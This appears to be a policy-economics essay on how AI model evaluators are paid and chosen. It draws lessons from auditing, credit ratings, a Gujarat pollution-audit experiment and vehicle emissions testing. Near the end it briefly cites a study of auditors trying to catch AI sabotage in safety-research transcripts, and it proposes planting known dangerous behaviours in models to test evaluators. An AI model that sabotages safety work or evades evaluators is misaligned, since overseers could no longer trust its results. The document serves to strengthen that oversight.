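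Unlike a car buyer, who can't easily judge a car's quality, a developer may know how thorough its evaluator was. But if the report's readers can't tell, and give every clean report the same credit, the developer gains nothing extra by paying for a thorough evaluation. It may even prefer a less thorough evaluator, whereas a car buyer wouldn't prefer a worse car.

Akerlof lists several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A guarantee moves the risk of poor quality to the seller, much as vigilant pay does. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying from that seller. An evaluator's reputation works like a brand name, and whether it is worth protecting depends on how much future business the evaluator expects.

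### Low opening bids and the value of keeping a client

Companies choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts, and those auditors sometimes do the first audit at a loss. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, offered an explanation, which Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, set out step by step. An auditor learns about a client during the first audit, which makes later audits cheaper to do and lets the auditor charge more than they cost. Auditors competing for a new client expect this profit, so they give it up in advance by charging less for the first audit.

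In an AI version, suppose a developer's first evaluation costs the evaluator $500,000, because it has to learn the developer's systems and build test software for them. Later evaluations cost it $300,000, and it can charge $400,000 for each because switching evaluators would be a nuisance for the developer. If evaluators expect to do three evaluations, the last two bring in $200,000 of profit, and competition pushes the opening bid down to $300,000. Over the three evaluations, fees and costs both total $1.1 million.

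After the first evaluation, the evaluator has lost $200,000 and recovers the money only if the developer keeps hiring it. The $200,000 of profit still to come gives the developer leverage over the evaluator and threatens its independence. The low bid isn't the source of that leverage, because the initial loss stays the same whatever the evaluator reports next, so a ban on low bids wouldn't remove the leverage. Dirk Simons of the University of Mannheim cites a European Union paper that found price competition to be especially fierce for large and prestigious audit clients. Frontier developers would be clients of that kind.

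Auditors also have a reputation among the companies that hire them. Bolten and Crockett pointed out in *How Independent Are the Independent Auditors?* that auditors competing for business will not want to be known as hardliners. A tough report could therefore improve an evaluator's reputation with readers but hurt it with developers.

But DeAngelo also argued that an auditor's other clients give it a reason to stay independent. If it bends the rules for one client and the public finds out, it risks losing all the others. The profits it expects from them act as a "collateral bond" that it forfeits if caught. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones, because they have more to lose.

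Simunic and Stein were not fully persuaded, because nobody had yet shown that auditors' costs fall much with experience of a client, and because the argument offered little explanation of why clients would want a good audit. They also questioned a second paper by DeAngelo from the same year, which defined audit quality as the chance that an auditor both discovers a problem and reports it. By that definition, an evaluator that detects 60% of unsafe models but reports only half of those is no better than one that detects 30% and reports them all. Simunic and Stein found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of *discovering* a problem very vague. An auditor with a lot to lose has a clear reason to report the problems it finds, but a less obvious reason to look for them.

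### When does honesty pay?

Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, state the general condition in words: certification works only if the certifier's reputation is worth more than it would gain from a false certificate. Allowing for the chance that nobody ever finds out, an evaluator does better by being honest when

*G* < *q* × *L*,

where *G* is the gain from a lenient report, *q* is the probability of exposure, and *L* is the future profit that the evaluator would lose if exposed.

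In a hypothetical market, two evaluators each expect $3 million in future profit. One has three large clients and the other has thirty small ones. Each finds a serious problem in a client's model and knows that reporting it will make the client leave. An evaluator caught hiding the problem would lose all its clients.

| | Three large clients | Thirty small clients |
|---|---|---|
| Future profit from each client | $1 million | $100,000 |
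| Gain from a lenient report (*G*) | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Loss if exposed (*L*) | $3 million | $3 million |
| Expected loss if *q* is 10% | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Honesty pays if *q* is above | 33% | 3.3% |

With a 10% chance of exposure, the evaluator with thirty clients reports the problem, while the one with three has a financial reason to hide it. Both have the same amount to lose and differ only in how much of their future profit comes from each client. In this example, that share equals the chance of exposure needed to remove the financial reason to hide a client's problem.

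Other assumptions change the threshold. If a developer drops its evaluator only half the time after an unwelcome finding, the required chance of exposure halves, to 17% for the evaluator with three clients. It doubles, to 67%, if the evaluator loses only half its business when exposed, or if exposure comes after it has collected half its future profit.

A large client may also attract more scrutiny, which raises *q*. This could explain a finding in *Does Size Matter?* (2000), a study of how auditors treat their biggest clients. Among companies in possible financial distress, the larger clients were more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive. The study attributes this to auditors protecting their reputations. A missed danger in a famous AI model would presumably attract more attention than one in an obscure model, which could encourage evaluators to be careful if the public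 can trace the miss to them.

The condition is much harder to satisfy for effort than for honesty, so an evaluator could easily care enough about its reputation to report what it finds but have little financial reason to search thoroughly. In the earlier example, an evaluator that saves money by cutting its detection rate from 0.6 to 0.1 misses an extra unsafe model in one evaluation out of ten. If outsiders discover one miss in ten, the lower detection rate raises the chance of exposure by only one percentage point per evaluation. With $3 million at stake, the expected loss is $30,000, so reputation alone would justify spending only $30,000 more on each evaluation. Even ten times that amount might not pay for one more specialist.

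Even when failures come to light, they are a poor guide to an auditor's quality. In an example from Simunic and Stein, one auditor catches 90% of serious errors and works for companies with a 20% chance of having one. Another catches 95% and works for companies with a 50% chance. After a clean report, the remaining chance of an error is about 2% for the first auditor's clients and 5% for the second's. The better auditor would have the worse record because riskier companies have more need of a good auditor.

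The source of an evaluator's income matters as well as the number of its clients. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, modelled a credit rating agency without competitors. They found that concern for its reputation keeps the agency honest if enough of its income comes from activities other than rating complex products, where leniency is most tempting. If complex products supply most of its income, the agency eventually becomes lax. It can repeatedly build a reputation with accurate ratings and then exploit it by selling inflated ones. They favour a "platform-pays" model, in which a central platform stands between the agency and the companies it rates.

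A consultancy that also tests banks' computer systems has more to lose from a dishonest AI evaluation than a specialist that depends on three frontier developers, but only if the banks would take their business elsewhere because of it. If they consider a missed biological-weapons risk irrelevant to their own needs, they will stay, and the consultancy's size will not discourage dishonesty. There are also too few frontier developers for a specialist to spread its income across many of them, so it would need other kinds of customer.

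*Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2014) presents a more optimistic model, in which concern for reputation leads agencies to give sound ratings even though the companies they rate pay them. This is consistent with the condition above, which a high chance of exposure or a large loss would satisfy. But reputation seems less likely to keep frontier AI evaluations sound than bond ratings, because a bond default is clear and usually public, while a dangerous capability may go unused for years.

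VoxEU's *Do reputational concerns lead to reliable ratings?* argues that wanting a good reputation is different from wanting to give reliable ratings. For example, if everyone believes a model is safe and one evaluator's tests suggest otherwise, the evaluator may fear that readers will doubt the tests before they doubt the model.

### Shopping for a clean report

Even if every evaluator is honest, a developer can mislead readers by choosing which reports they see. The same can happen with credit ratings, which grade the risk that a borrower will default. Jeon and Lovo describe two fees, one for assessing the borrower and another for publishing the rating. A borrower that dislikes the likely rating can decline to pay the second fee and try another agency, and investors may never learn about the first agency's rating.

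Suppose a developer hires several evaluators, each with a 60% chance of detecting that a model is unsafe, and publishes one clean report if it gets any. Assume that the evaluators' misses are independent, that none raises false alarms, and that 20% of models are unsafe. The table compares this selective publication with a rule that the developer must publish every report.

| Evaluators hired | Chance that an unsafe model gets at least one clean report | Risk that the model is unsafe if the developer publishes only a clean report | Risk if it publishes all reports and all are clean |
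|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 64% | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 78% | 16.4% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 92% | 18.7% | 0.3% |

Three evaluations can therefore leave the reader with a risk of 16.4% or 1.6%, depending on the publication rules. In practice, evaluators' misses overlap, which would weaken both effects. A reader who suspects shopping can partly allow for it, but a trusting reader who sees a single clean report will put the risk at 9.1%, however many evaluators the developer tried.

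Developers can shop for a clean report more easily when tests are unreliable. If each test detects an unsafe model 90% of the time, three attempts give a 27% chance of at least one clean report. If each test detects it only 30% of the time, the chance is 97%. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) model the same effect in credit ratings. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) summarises their model as one in which the agencies all report truthfully, but noisier information gives borrowers more opportunity to shop around and take advantage of naive investors.

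Bolton and colleagues (*Journal of Finance*, 2012) allow the agencies to lie as well. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and an agency receives an imperfect signal of its quality. The agency proposes a rating, and the borrower pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors recognize inflated ratings, while others take them at face value. The agency's reputation suffers if an investment with a good rating defaults.

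In these models, two competing rating agencies often serve the market worse than one. Investors could learn more from two ratings than from one, but a second agency also gives the borrower another place to shop for a favourable rating. Agencies inflate ratings more in boom times, when more investors are trusting and exposure is less likely, and they favour borrowers who bring them large or repeated business. If the same holds for AI, adding evaluators without changing who decides what to publish could make clean reports less informative. Extra evaluators are very useful when developers have to publish everything, so this wouldn't mean that AI needs a monopoly evaluator.

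Bolton and colleagues consider making borrowers pay rating agencies upfront, whatever the rating. In their model, this removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but borrowers can still hide ratings they dislike, so the rule also requires compulsory disclosure. Like other flat fees, upfront payment may also weaken agencies' incentive to invest in accuracy, and Bolton and colleagues suggest that someone may need to oversee the agencies' methods. OpenAI's policy of paying outside assessors regardless of their results addresses the incentive to inflate those results, but its evaluators still need its approval to publish.

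### Why a developer might pay for a tougher evaluator

So far the developer has had little reason to want a thorough evaluation. Simunic and Stein argue that company managers often do want a credible auditor, because investors and lenders protect themselves. A bank that doubts a company's accounts charges more interest or refuses the loan. The managers bear the cost, so they will pay for a respected auditor if its name removes enough of the bank's doubt. Companies that used a local accountant often switch to a well-known national firm when they first sell shares to the public.

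In this argument, the demand for credibility rises with the probability of a serious error and the damage it would do. Suppose an unsafe AI model would cost a developer's customers $10 million, and developers fix whatever their evaluators find. With the detection rates and the 20% risk used earlier, the better evaluation catches one more unsafe model in every ten tested, which saves customers an average of $1 million per model tested. If customers know which kind of evaluator tested the model and adjust what they are willing to pay, the developer could spend up to $1 million more on a good evaluator without being worse off.

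In this calculation, a tougher test benefits the average developer only if the problems it finds are fixed. A test that only sorted models into safe and unsafe would raise the price of some and lower the price of others, with no gain on average. A developer that privately knows its model is safe would still gain, because a tough test would distinguish it from less careful competitors.

Evidence on whether respected auditors earn more is mixed. *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* (2018) predicts that the premium an auditor can charge rises with its reputation and resources. Among the early studies that Simunic and Stein review, a study of 397 American audits found that the eight largest firms charged no more than their smaller competitors, but a study of 136 Australian companies found that they charged significantly more. Simunic and Stein warn that big firms' lower costs may hide a premium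 for quality.

They also argue that an auditor can't sell thorough audits to some clients and light ones to others under the same name, because readers see only the name. By that reasoning, an AI evaluator that accepts a rushed job with poor access makes its reports less valuable to every other client. An evaluator with a valuable name has a commercial reason to refuse such work, if it can afford to.

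### Demand from companies that build on frontier models

Business customers are a plausible source of pressure for safety, since they can lose money when a model misbehaves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. Each firm then negotiates an access fee, decides how much safety training to add, and competes for customers. Accidents directly cost only the firms money, but the provider still has a reason to invest in safety because firms will pay more for a safer model.

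Each firm's own safety investment is

*k* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^ρ).

Here *n* is the provider's investment and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well that investment carries over to the firm's particular task. The firm wants a total level of safety *k*ₘ, which is higher when accidents are costlier, so it adds to what the provider supplies until it reaches that level.

Competition encourages firms to invest in safety, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. With five firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on the paper's measure of similarity, with a learning exponent of 1), Tsoy's formulas give a target *k*ₘ about 50% above the level that would maximise the industry's joint profit. This target is still slightly below the best level when consumers' gains are also counted. But competition can also reduce total investment in safety, because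 it leaves each firm with less profit to protect.

The provider tends to invest too little, because its work benefits every firm but bargaining gives it only part of the gain. If it captures half the gain, charges by subscription and has a ρ of 0.5, it invests a quarter of what would be best for the industry. As long as the firms still add their own safety training, they make up the shortfall, so the products end up just as safe but at a higher cost. With enough firms to serve, the provider may invest so much that the firms don't need to add any training.

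If a regulator makes the provider liable for accidents by shifting some of the firms' existing liability to it, the provider raises its fees and safety stays the same. Adding new liability increases investment if safety work can prevent most accidents, but otherwise it can reduce investment by making the business less profitable.

Tsoy's model has no evaluators. The firms know how much the provider has invested in safety before they negotiate, and regulators' audits work perfectly at a fixed cost. Real firms would have to rely on someone's report, and would then have to judge the evaluator who wrote it. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives better advice about cancellations, but it has little reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help a stranger attack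 a hospital's network.

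## Experiments that changed how inspectors are paid and chosen

The models described so far predict that companies that choose and pay their own inspectors will tend to get lenient ones. Economists have tested this by changing who picks the inspectors, who pays them and whether anyone checks their work. The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

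### The ordinary system in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. In the class of plants the experiment covered, each plant hires a private audit firm and pays it directly. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke, and send their report to the plant and the regulator.

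The written rules looked strict. Every audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to get a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports and close plants that filed no report.

Prices suggested that many of the audits weren't real. Auditing a textile plant properly cost about 40,000 rupees ($800 at the time), but plants in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000, which wouldn't have covered all the sampling and laboratory work. Everyone involved told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator gave them only a cursory review.

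### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 small and medium-sized plants that were due for private audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. By random draw, 233 of them went into a treatment group and 240 stayed in the ordinary system. The treatment had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
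2. A central fund, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit. This covered the average cost of the work plus a small margin.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not when one would happen.
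4. In the second year only, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The accuracy payment let an auditor earn the top rate by correctly reporting that a plant was clean, which bounty pay does not. The scheme is closer to vigilant pay, with back-checks to discover misses.

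To learn the truth about plants in the ordinary system as well, the researchers sent the same colleges to back-check a sample of them near the end of the second year. They did not warn the auditors or share the results with the regulator.

### What happened to the reports

In the ordinary system, auditors made up readings. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

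The table covers all the pollutants that the researchers compared.

| | Ordinary system | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| False "compliant" readings, as a share of all readings | 29% | 5% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |
| Chance that a "compliant" reading was really a violation | 34% | 8% |

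The treatment cut false "compliant" readings by about 80%. The last two rows show how much more reliable a clean report was under the new system. They are derived from the paper's estimates, assuming that auditors never invented a violation.

The 35% and 86% figures reflect both whether auditors found a violation and whether they were willing to report it, so they aren't pure detection rates. The experiment can't show how many auditors skipped the measurements and how many took them and then changed the numbers.

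The improvement came from the same audit firms reporting differently, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Comparing each firm with itself over the two years, Duflo and colleagues found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the treatment group than at those in the control group. Higher income alone is also unlikely to explain the auditors' greater honesty, since a firm could have spent the extra money on better work at all its plants.

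### Real pollution and the cost of the scheme

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because the regulator threatened severe penalties mainly for extreme violations, so accurate audits gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to cut pollution. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings less than 1.5 times the limit.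 The average reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant, including the cost of cutting pollution, and the benefit at about $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive, partly because they had to assume how much harm each unit of pollution does.

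India has since adopted one part of the design nationally. Under its Environment Audit Rules of August 2025, officials assign registered auditors to projects at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that the rules are unclear about who holds which powers and not transparent enough, which could undermine the auditors' credibility.

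### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four parts, because treatment plants received them as a package and the sample was too small to test each one alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee or share it with the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract clients even with back-checks. And at the old price, randomly assigned auditors could not have afforded to take the measurements.

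Auditors reported higher pollution at plants in the treatment group from the first season, a year before the accuracy payments began. A flat fee therefore seems to have been compatible with better auditing once someone other than the plant chose the auditors and checked their work. In the Bova model, a flat fee does not improve quality, but that model has no back-checks and no risk of losing future work.

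When the accuracy payments began, reported pollution at treatment plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after allowing for earlier trends. This suggests that the payments helped too, but the evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison because something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks helped. Once the colleges began checking plants in the ordinary system, audit firms that had recently been checked reported more accurately at those plants, presumably because they realised they might be checked there too.

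The payments alone probably weren't large enough to make auditors honest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who switched from inventing readings to taking them would spend about 26,000 rupees more per audit, but the average fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than in the ordinary system. Even in the second year, falling from the top pay band to the bottom one cost an auditor 17,500 rupees, less than it could save by inventing everything. On these averages, the auditors must have had other reasons for taking real readings, such as fear of losing their place in the scheme or their licence.

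### Choosing the auditor and paying it

A laboratory experiment separates two changes that were made together in Gujarat: who chooses the auditor and who pays. In *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés asked people playing auditors to judge from ambiguous evidence whether a firm's working practices were good or bad. The fee was always 60 tokens. In one version the firm chose the auditor and paid the fee, in another it paid but did not choose, and in a third it did neither.

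| | Firm chooses and pays | Firm only pays | Firm does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable reports, first study | 74% | 60% | 64% |
| Favourable reports, second study | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| Favourable reports when the evidence pointed to bad practices, second study | 42% | 20% | 21% |

Auditors were more lenient when the firm had chosen them, but not when it had only paid them. The overall difference in the second study could be due to chance, but the difference was much clearer when the evidence suggested bad practices, which is when leniency does the most harm.

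Auditors seemed to be returning a favour to the firms that had chosen them, since they didn't have a higher opinion of those firms. Firms preferred lenient auditors when they could choose. The firm with first pick chose auditors with the most favourable records 65% of the time, while the other firms did so between 34% and 42% of the time.

An AI developer might therefore be able to keep paying for its evaluations as long as someone else picks the evaluator, which would be much easier to arrange than a new source of funding. But the fee in this experiment was fixed, so a firm couldn't offer more for a more favorable report. The auditors were also given their evidence. Pensamiento and Valdés deliberately left out the effort of gathering it, partly because social auditors have little control over how detailed an audit is. AI evaluators have a great deal of control over how hard they look, so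 the experiment is evidence about whether they would report a problem, but it offers little evidence about whether they would find one.

Another option is to let the people who rely on the report choose the auditor. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, set up experimental markets in which either managers or investors could hire and fire the auditor, and directly measured how often auditors compromised their independence. Auditors did so less often when investors had that power. Investors lose money if a company's accounts are false, so they have a reason to choose carefully. The closest equivalents for AI would be business customers and insurers, who care about only some of the possible harms.

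### What protects buyers who can't judge quality?

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), the largest laboratory study of credence goods, tested four possible protections for buyers. In it, 936 students played buyers and expert sellers for real money over 16 rounds. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or serious, and only the seller knew which. A minor treatment cost the seller 2 points and a major one cost 6. Not counting the price, a buyer gained 10 points if the treatment was sufficient and nothing if a serious problem got only the minor treatment.

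The study varied four things in every combination:

- liability, meaning that the seller had to provide a sufficient treatment;
- verifiability, meaning that the buyer could see which treatment the seller had provided and paid the price for that one;
- reputation, meaning that buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before;
- competition, meaning that each buyer could choose among four sellers.

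In theory, either liability or verifiability is enough to make a market efficient. The table shows the share of the possible gains from trade that each market achieved.

| | Neither protection | Verifiability | Liability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reputation or competition | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Reputation | 27% | 30% | 72% | 71% |
| Competition | 13% | 34% | 92% | 88% |
| Reputation and competition | 14% | 46% | 96% | 93% |

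Liability made a large difference, but verifiability alone made none. Without liability, sellers gave insufficient treatment to more than half of the buyers with serious problems, whether or not those buyers could see what they had received.

Verifiability was supposed to let buyers find sellers who had no reason to skimp because their prices gave them the same profit on both treatments. Only about 4% of the prices met that condition. The most common prices were 6 points for the minor treatment and 8 for the major, which look fair but give the seller a profit of 4 on the minor treatment and 2 on the major. Likewise, an AI developer that published exactly which tests its evaluator ran would do little for quality if the evaluator still earned more by running fewer.

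Competition lowered prices by about two points and brought in many more buyers, but it didn't improve treatment when there was no liability or verifiability. In that market, sellers undertreated 73% of serious problems with competition and 53% without it, although the difference could be due to chance. Reputation had little effect on the overall gains. Buyers knew only their own experience with a seller, and a buyer with a minor problem could never catch a seller skimping. Dulleck and colleagues note that reputation had worked much better in earlier experiments where buyers always discovered cheating.

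Some sellers were honest even in the market with no protections, where 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in every round. A similar share always provided the cheap one.

The result for liability is less useful than it looks, because the software prevented sellers from undertreating anyone. Dulleck and colleagues point out that strict liability is hard to impose in real markets, because a court has to be able to verify the outcome, and the outcome may also depend on what the customer did. Both problems would arise if someone sued an AI evaluator over a missed danger. The sellers in the experiment also diagnosed every problem perfectly and for free, whereas finding the problem is most of an AI evaluator's work.

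### How much carries over to AI

The Gujarat experiment is the closest of these cases to AI evaluation, because its auditors had to spend money to find anything out. Its main lesson is that the same firms report differently when someone other than the company they audit chooses, pays and checks them. That probably applies to AI evaluators as well, but the back-checks are much harder to transfer.

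Pollution is measured as a number and compared with a legal limit, and a second team can repeat the measurement with standard equipment. This back-check can catch an invented reading even at a clean plant, because the two numbers won't match. But if an AI evaluator reports only that it found nothing dangerous, a back-check of a safe model will produce the same result, however little work the evaluator did. If the model is unsafe, a back-check will catch a careless evaluator only if the second team finds what the first one missed.

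Back-checks are also less likely to expose a poor evaluator that does few evaluations. A Gujarat audit team could cover 15 plants and visit each three times. If each visit had a 20% chance of a back-check, a team with a full workload was almost certain to face several a year. At the same rate, an AI evaluator with three evaluations a year would have a 49% chance of facing any. Suppose that one model in five is unsafe, that a low-quality evaluator detects 10% of unsafe models, and that back-checkers find 60% of what it misses. The chance of exposing that evaluator in a given year is then about 6%. Checking every evaluation would raise it to about 29%, but would mean paying for all the work twice.

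AI models are easier to recheck than factories in one respect, because a second team can test an exact copy of the model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. Back-checks should work reasonably well when an evaluator reports a score on a defined test or claims to have read a certain number of transcripts. They are less suited to a general judgement that a model is safe, since two competent teams may get different levels of performance from the model and have no agreed limit to compare them with.

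Duflo and colleagues mention another approach, from a theoretical paper by Rahman, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes what is being inspected and checks whether the inspector reports it. They considered back-checks a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution already varies. For AI, planted flaws may be the better choice. Someone could train a model to have a known dangerous behaviour and include it among an evaluator's normal assignments. An evaluator that detects 10% of such flaws would miss three in a row 73% of the time, compared with 6% for one that detects 60%. Three planted flaws would therefore reveal far more about an evaluator's quality than three clean reports on ordinary models. It would be difficult, though, to make the flaws realistic enough that success at finding them predicts success at finding natural ones.

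Random assignment is also harder with few participants. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all qualified to do much the same job. AI evaluators specialise, and a random draw might assign experts in testing for deception to test a model for biological risks. With few evaluators and developers, the same ones will also deal with each other repeatedly, so a developer could reward leniency later with other work. Ranking evaluators against each other, as was done for the accuracy payments, would make little sense with only four of them.

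Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to spend heavily on learning about a client, as is often the case with frontier developers. They also say that reputation may work better in concentrated markets, but that recent American experience shows it isn't enough without regulators. In Gujarat, the regulator could act on audit results by closing a plant. Unless someone can act on the results of AI evaluations, improving them might lead to better reports without changing what developers do.

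No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied how AI evaluators are paid or chosen. The nearest study of human auditors, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), analysed 104 audits by 25 people but did not tie their pay to detection or compare ways of paying them. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) used 330 participants to test how disclosing the quality of AI systems affects a market, but did not study the systems' inspectors. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses a computer simulation to study evaluators who depend on the companies they evaluate for revenue. An experiment with planted flaws could compare flat fees with pay based on accuracy, and could recruit individual testers if there were too few evaluation organisations to form two groups.

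## Evidence from credit ratings, vehicle tests and other inspection markets

The Gujarat regulator let economists randomly assign new rules in an inspection market, which few governments have done. Elsewhere, researchers have had to rely on changes they didn't control, such as a new competitor or a new law. Their studies cover millions of inspections, but it is harder to tell what caused the differences they found.

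### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated American credit ratings. A third agency, Fitch, then grew from issuing fewer than one in ten bond ratings in the median industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used this growth to study how competition affected the ratings issued by Moody's and S&P.

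Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport. Becker and Milbourn could therefore check whether ratings changed more where Fitch gained more, after allowing for nationwide trends and permanent differences between industries.

Ratings became more generous as Fitch's market share rose. An increase of 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) in that share was associated with a rating one notch higher for about one firm in five. When each firm was compared only with itself over time, the estimate fell to one in nine and became less certain. The effect was larger for heavily indebted firms, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

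Ratings also became less informative. They were less closely correlated with the interest rates that investors demanded, and they predicted defaults less accurately. A firm that S&P rated as speculative was 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as one it rated investment-grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

Fitch didn't pick its industries at random, so something else could explain these results. But its share had no clear relation to an industry's borrowing or profits, which makes a boom an unlikely explanation. Accounting figures predicted defaults just as well where Fitch had a large share, so defaults there weren't harder to foresee. Shopping for ratings is unlikely to be the main cause, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every American corporate bond whether or not the borrower paid. Becker and Milbourn favour a reputational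 explanation, in which a third competitor left each agency with less future profit to lose by being inaccurate.

Other economists dispute the result. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) repeated the test with further controls for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The effect may also depend on which competitor gains share. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. That study, which covers 2000 to 2016, also found that regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

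### Vehicle tests with more garages nearby

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at a price fixed by law, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. The test earns them little, but a loyal customer can bring in thousands of dollars of repair work. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

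A study of 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 found that each extra garage within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. This estimate allows for the area and for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Since 7% of cars failed, each extra garage meant that roughly one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead.

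An effect that small could easily have an innocent cause, so Bennett and colleagues looked at where it appeared. The table combines their estimates.

| Tests | Change in pass rate for each extra garage nearby (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Garages open to the public | +0.09 |
| Garages that test only their own organisation's fleet | −0.82 |
| Cars from model years 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 onwards | about 0 |
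| Established garages | +0.07 |
| Garages in their first year of testing | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | about 0 |

The best evidence of cheating is that competition raised pass rates only for older cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's stored error codes, but this also resets several internal monitors, which need a substantial drive before they are ready again. The test allows two unready monitors in cars built before 2001 and only one in later cars, so the trick works better on older cars. The result for luxury cars is also consistent with cheating, since their owners are less likely to switch garages.

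Two other rows are less convincing. Pass rates at fleet garages fell sharply as the number of nearby garages rose, although Bennett and colleagues expected no effect because fleet garages don't compete for customers. This suggests that crowded areas differ in ways the controls miss. New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones, and Bennett and colleagues describe them as leading a "race to the bottom". But new garages' pass rate started almost a full point lower. On these figures, a new garage would be more lenient than an established one only if it had at least five others nearby, which was true of about 6% of garages.

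Other evidence suggests that cheating on emissions tests is more common than these small effects imply. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its limits, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

### From one testing station to two

Competition had a much larger effect in Chile, where many towns have only one testing station. The government decides how many companies may operate in each area, awards the contracts by public tender, and bans stations from doing repairs or advertising. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studied 13 areas where the government added a competitor between 2015 and 2024. It used 15 million inspections of older vehicles and compared the same vehicle at the same station before and after the change.

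A new competitor raised the overall pass rate at existing stations by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate on the emissions part of the test rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected about half as many cars on emissions. Pass rates began to rise about six months before the competitor opened, apparently because stations wanted to be known for easy passes by the time drivers had a choice.

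The effect was strongest where a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where many stations already compete, they found almost no effect, despite other evidence of cheating there. The New York study may therefore have found only a small effect because competition had already done most of its damage.

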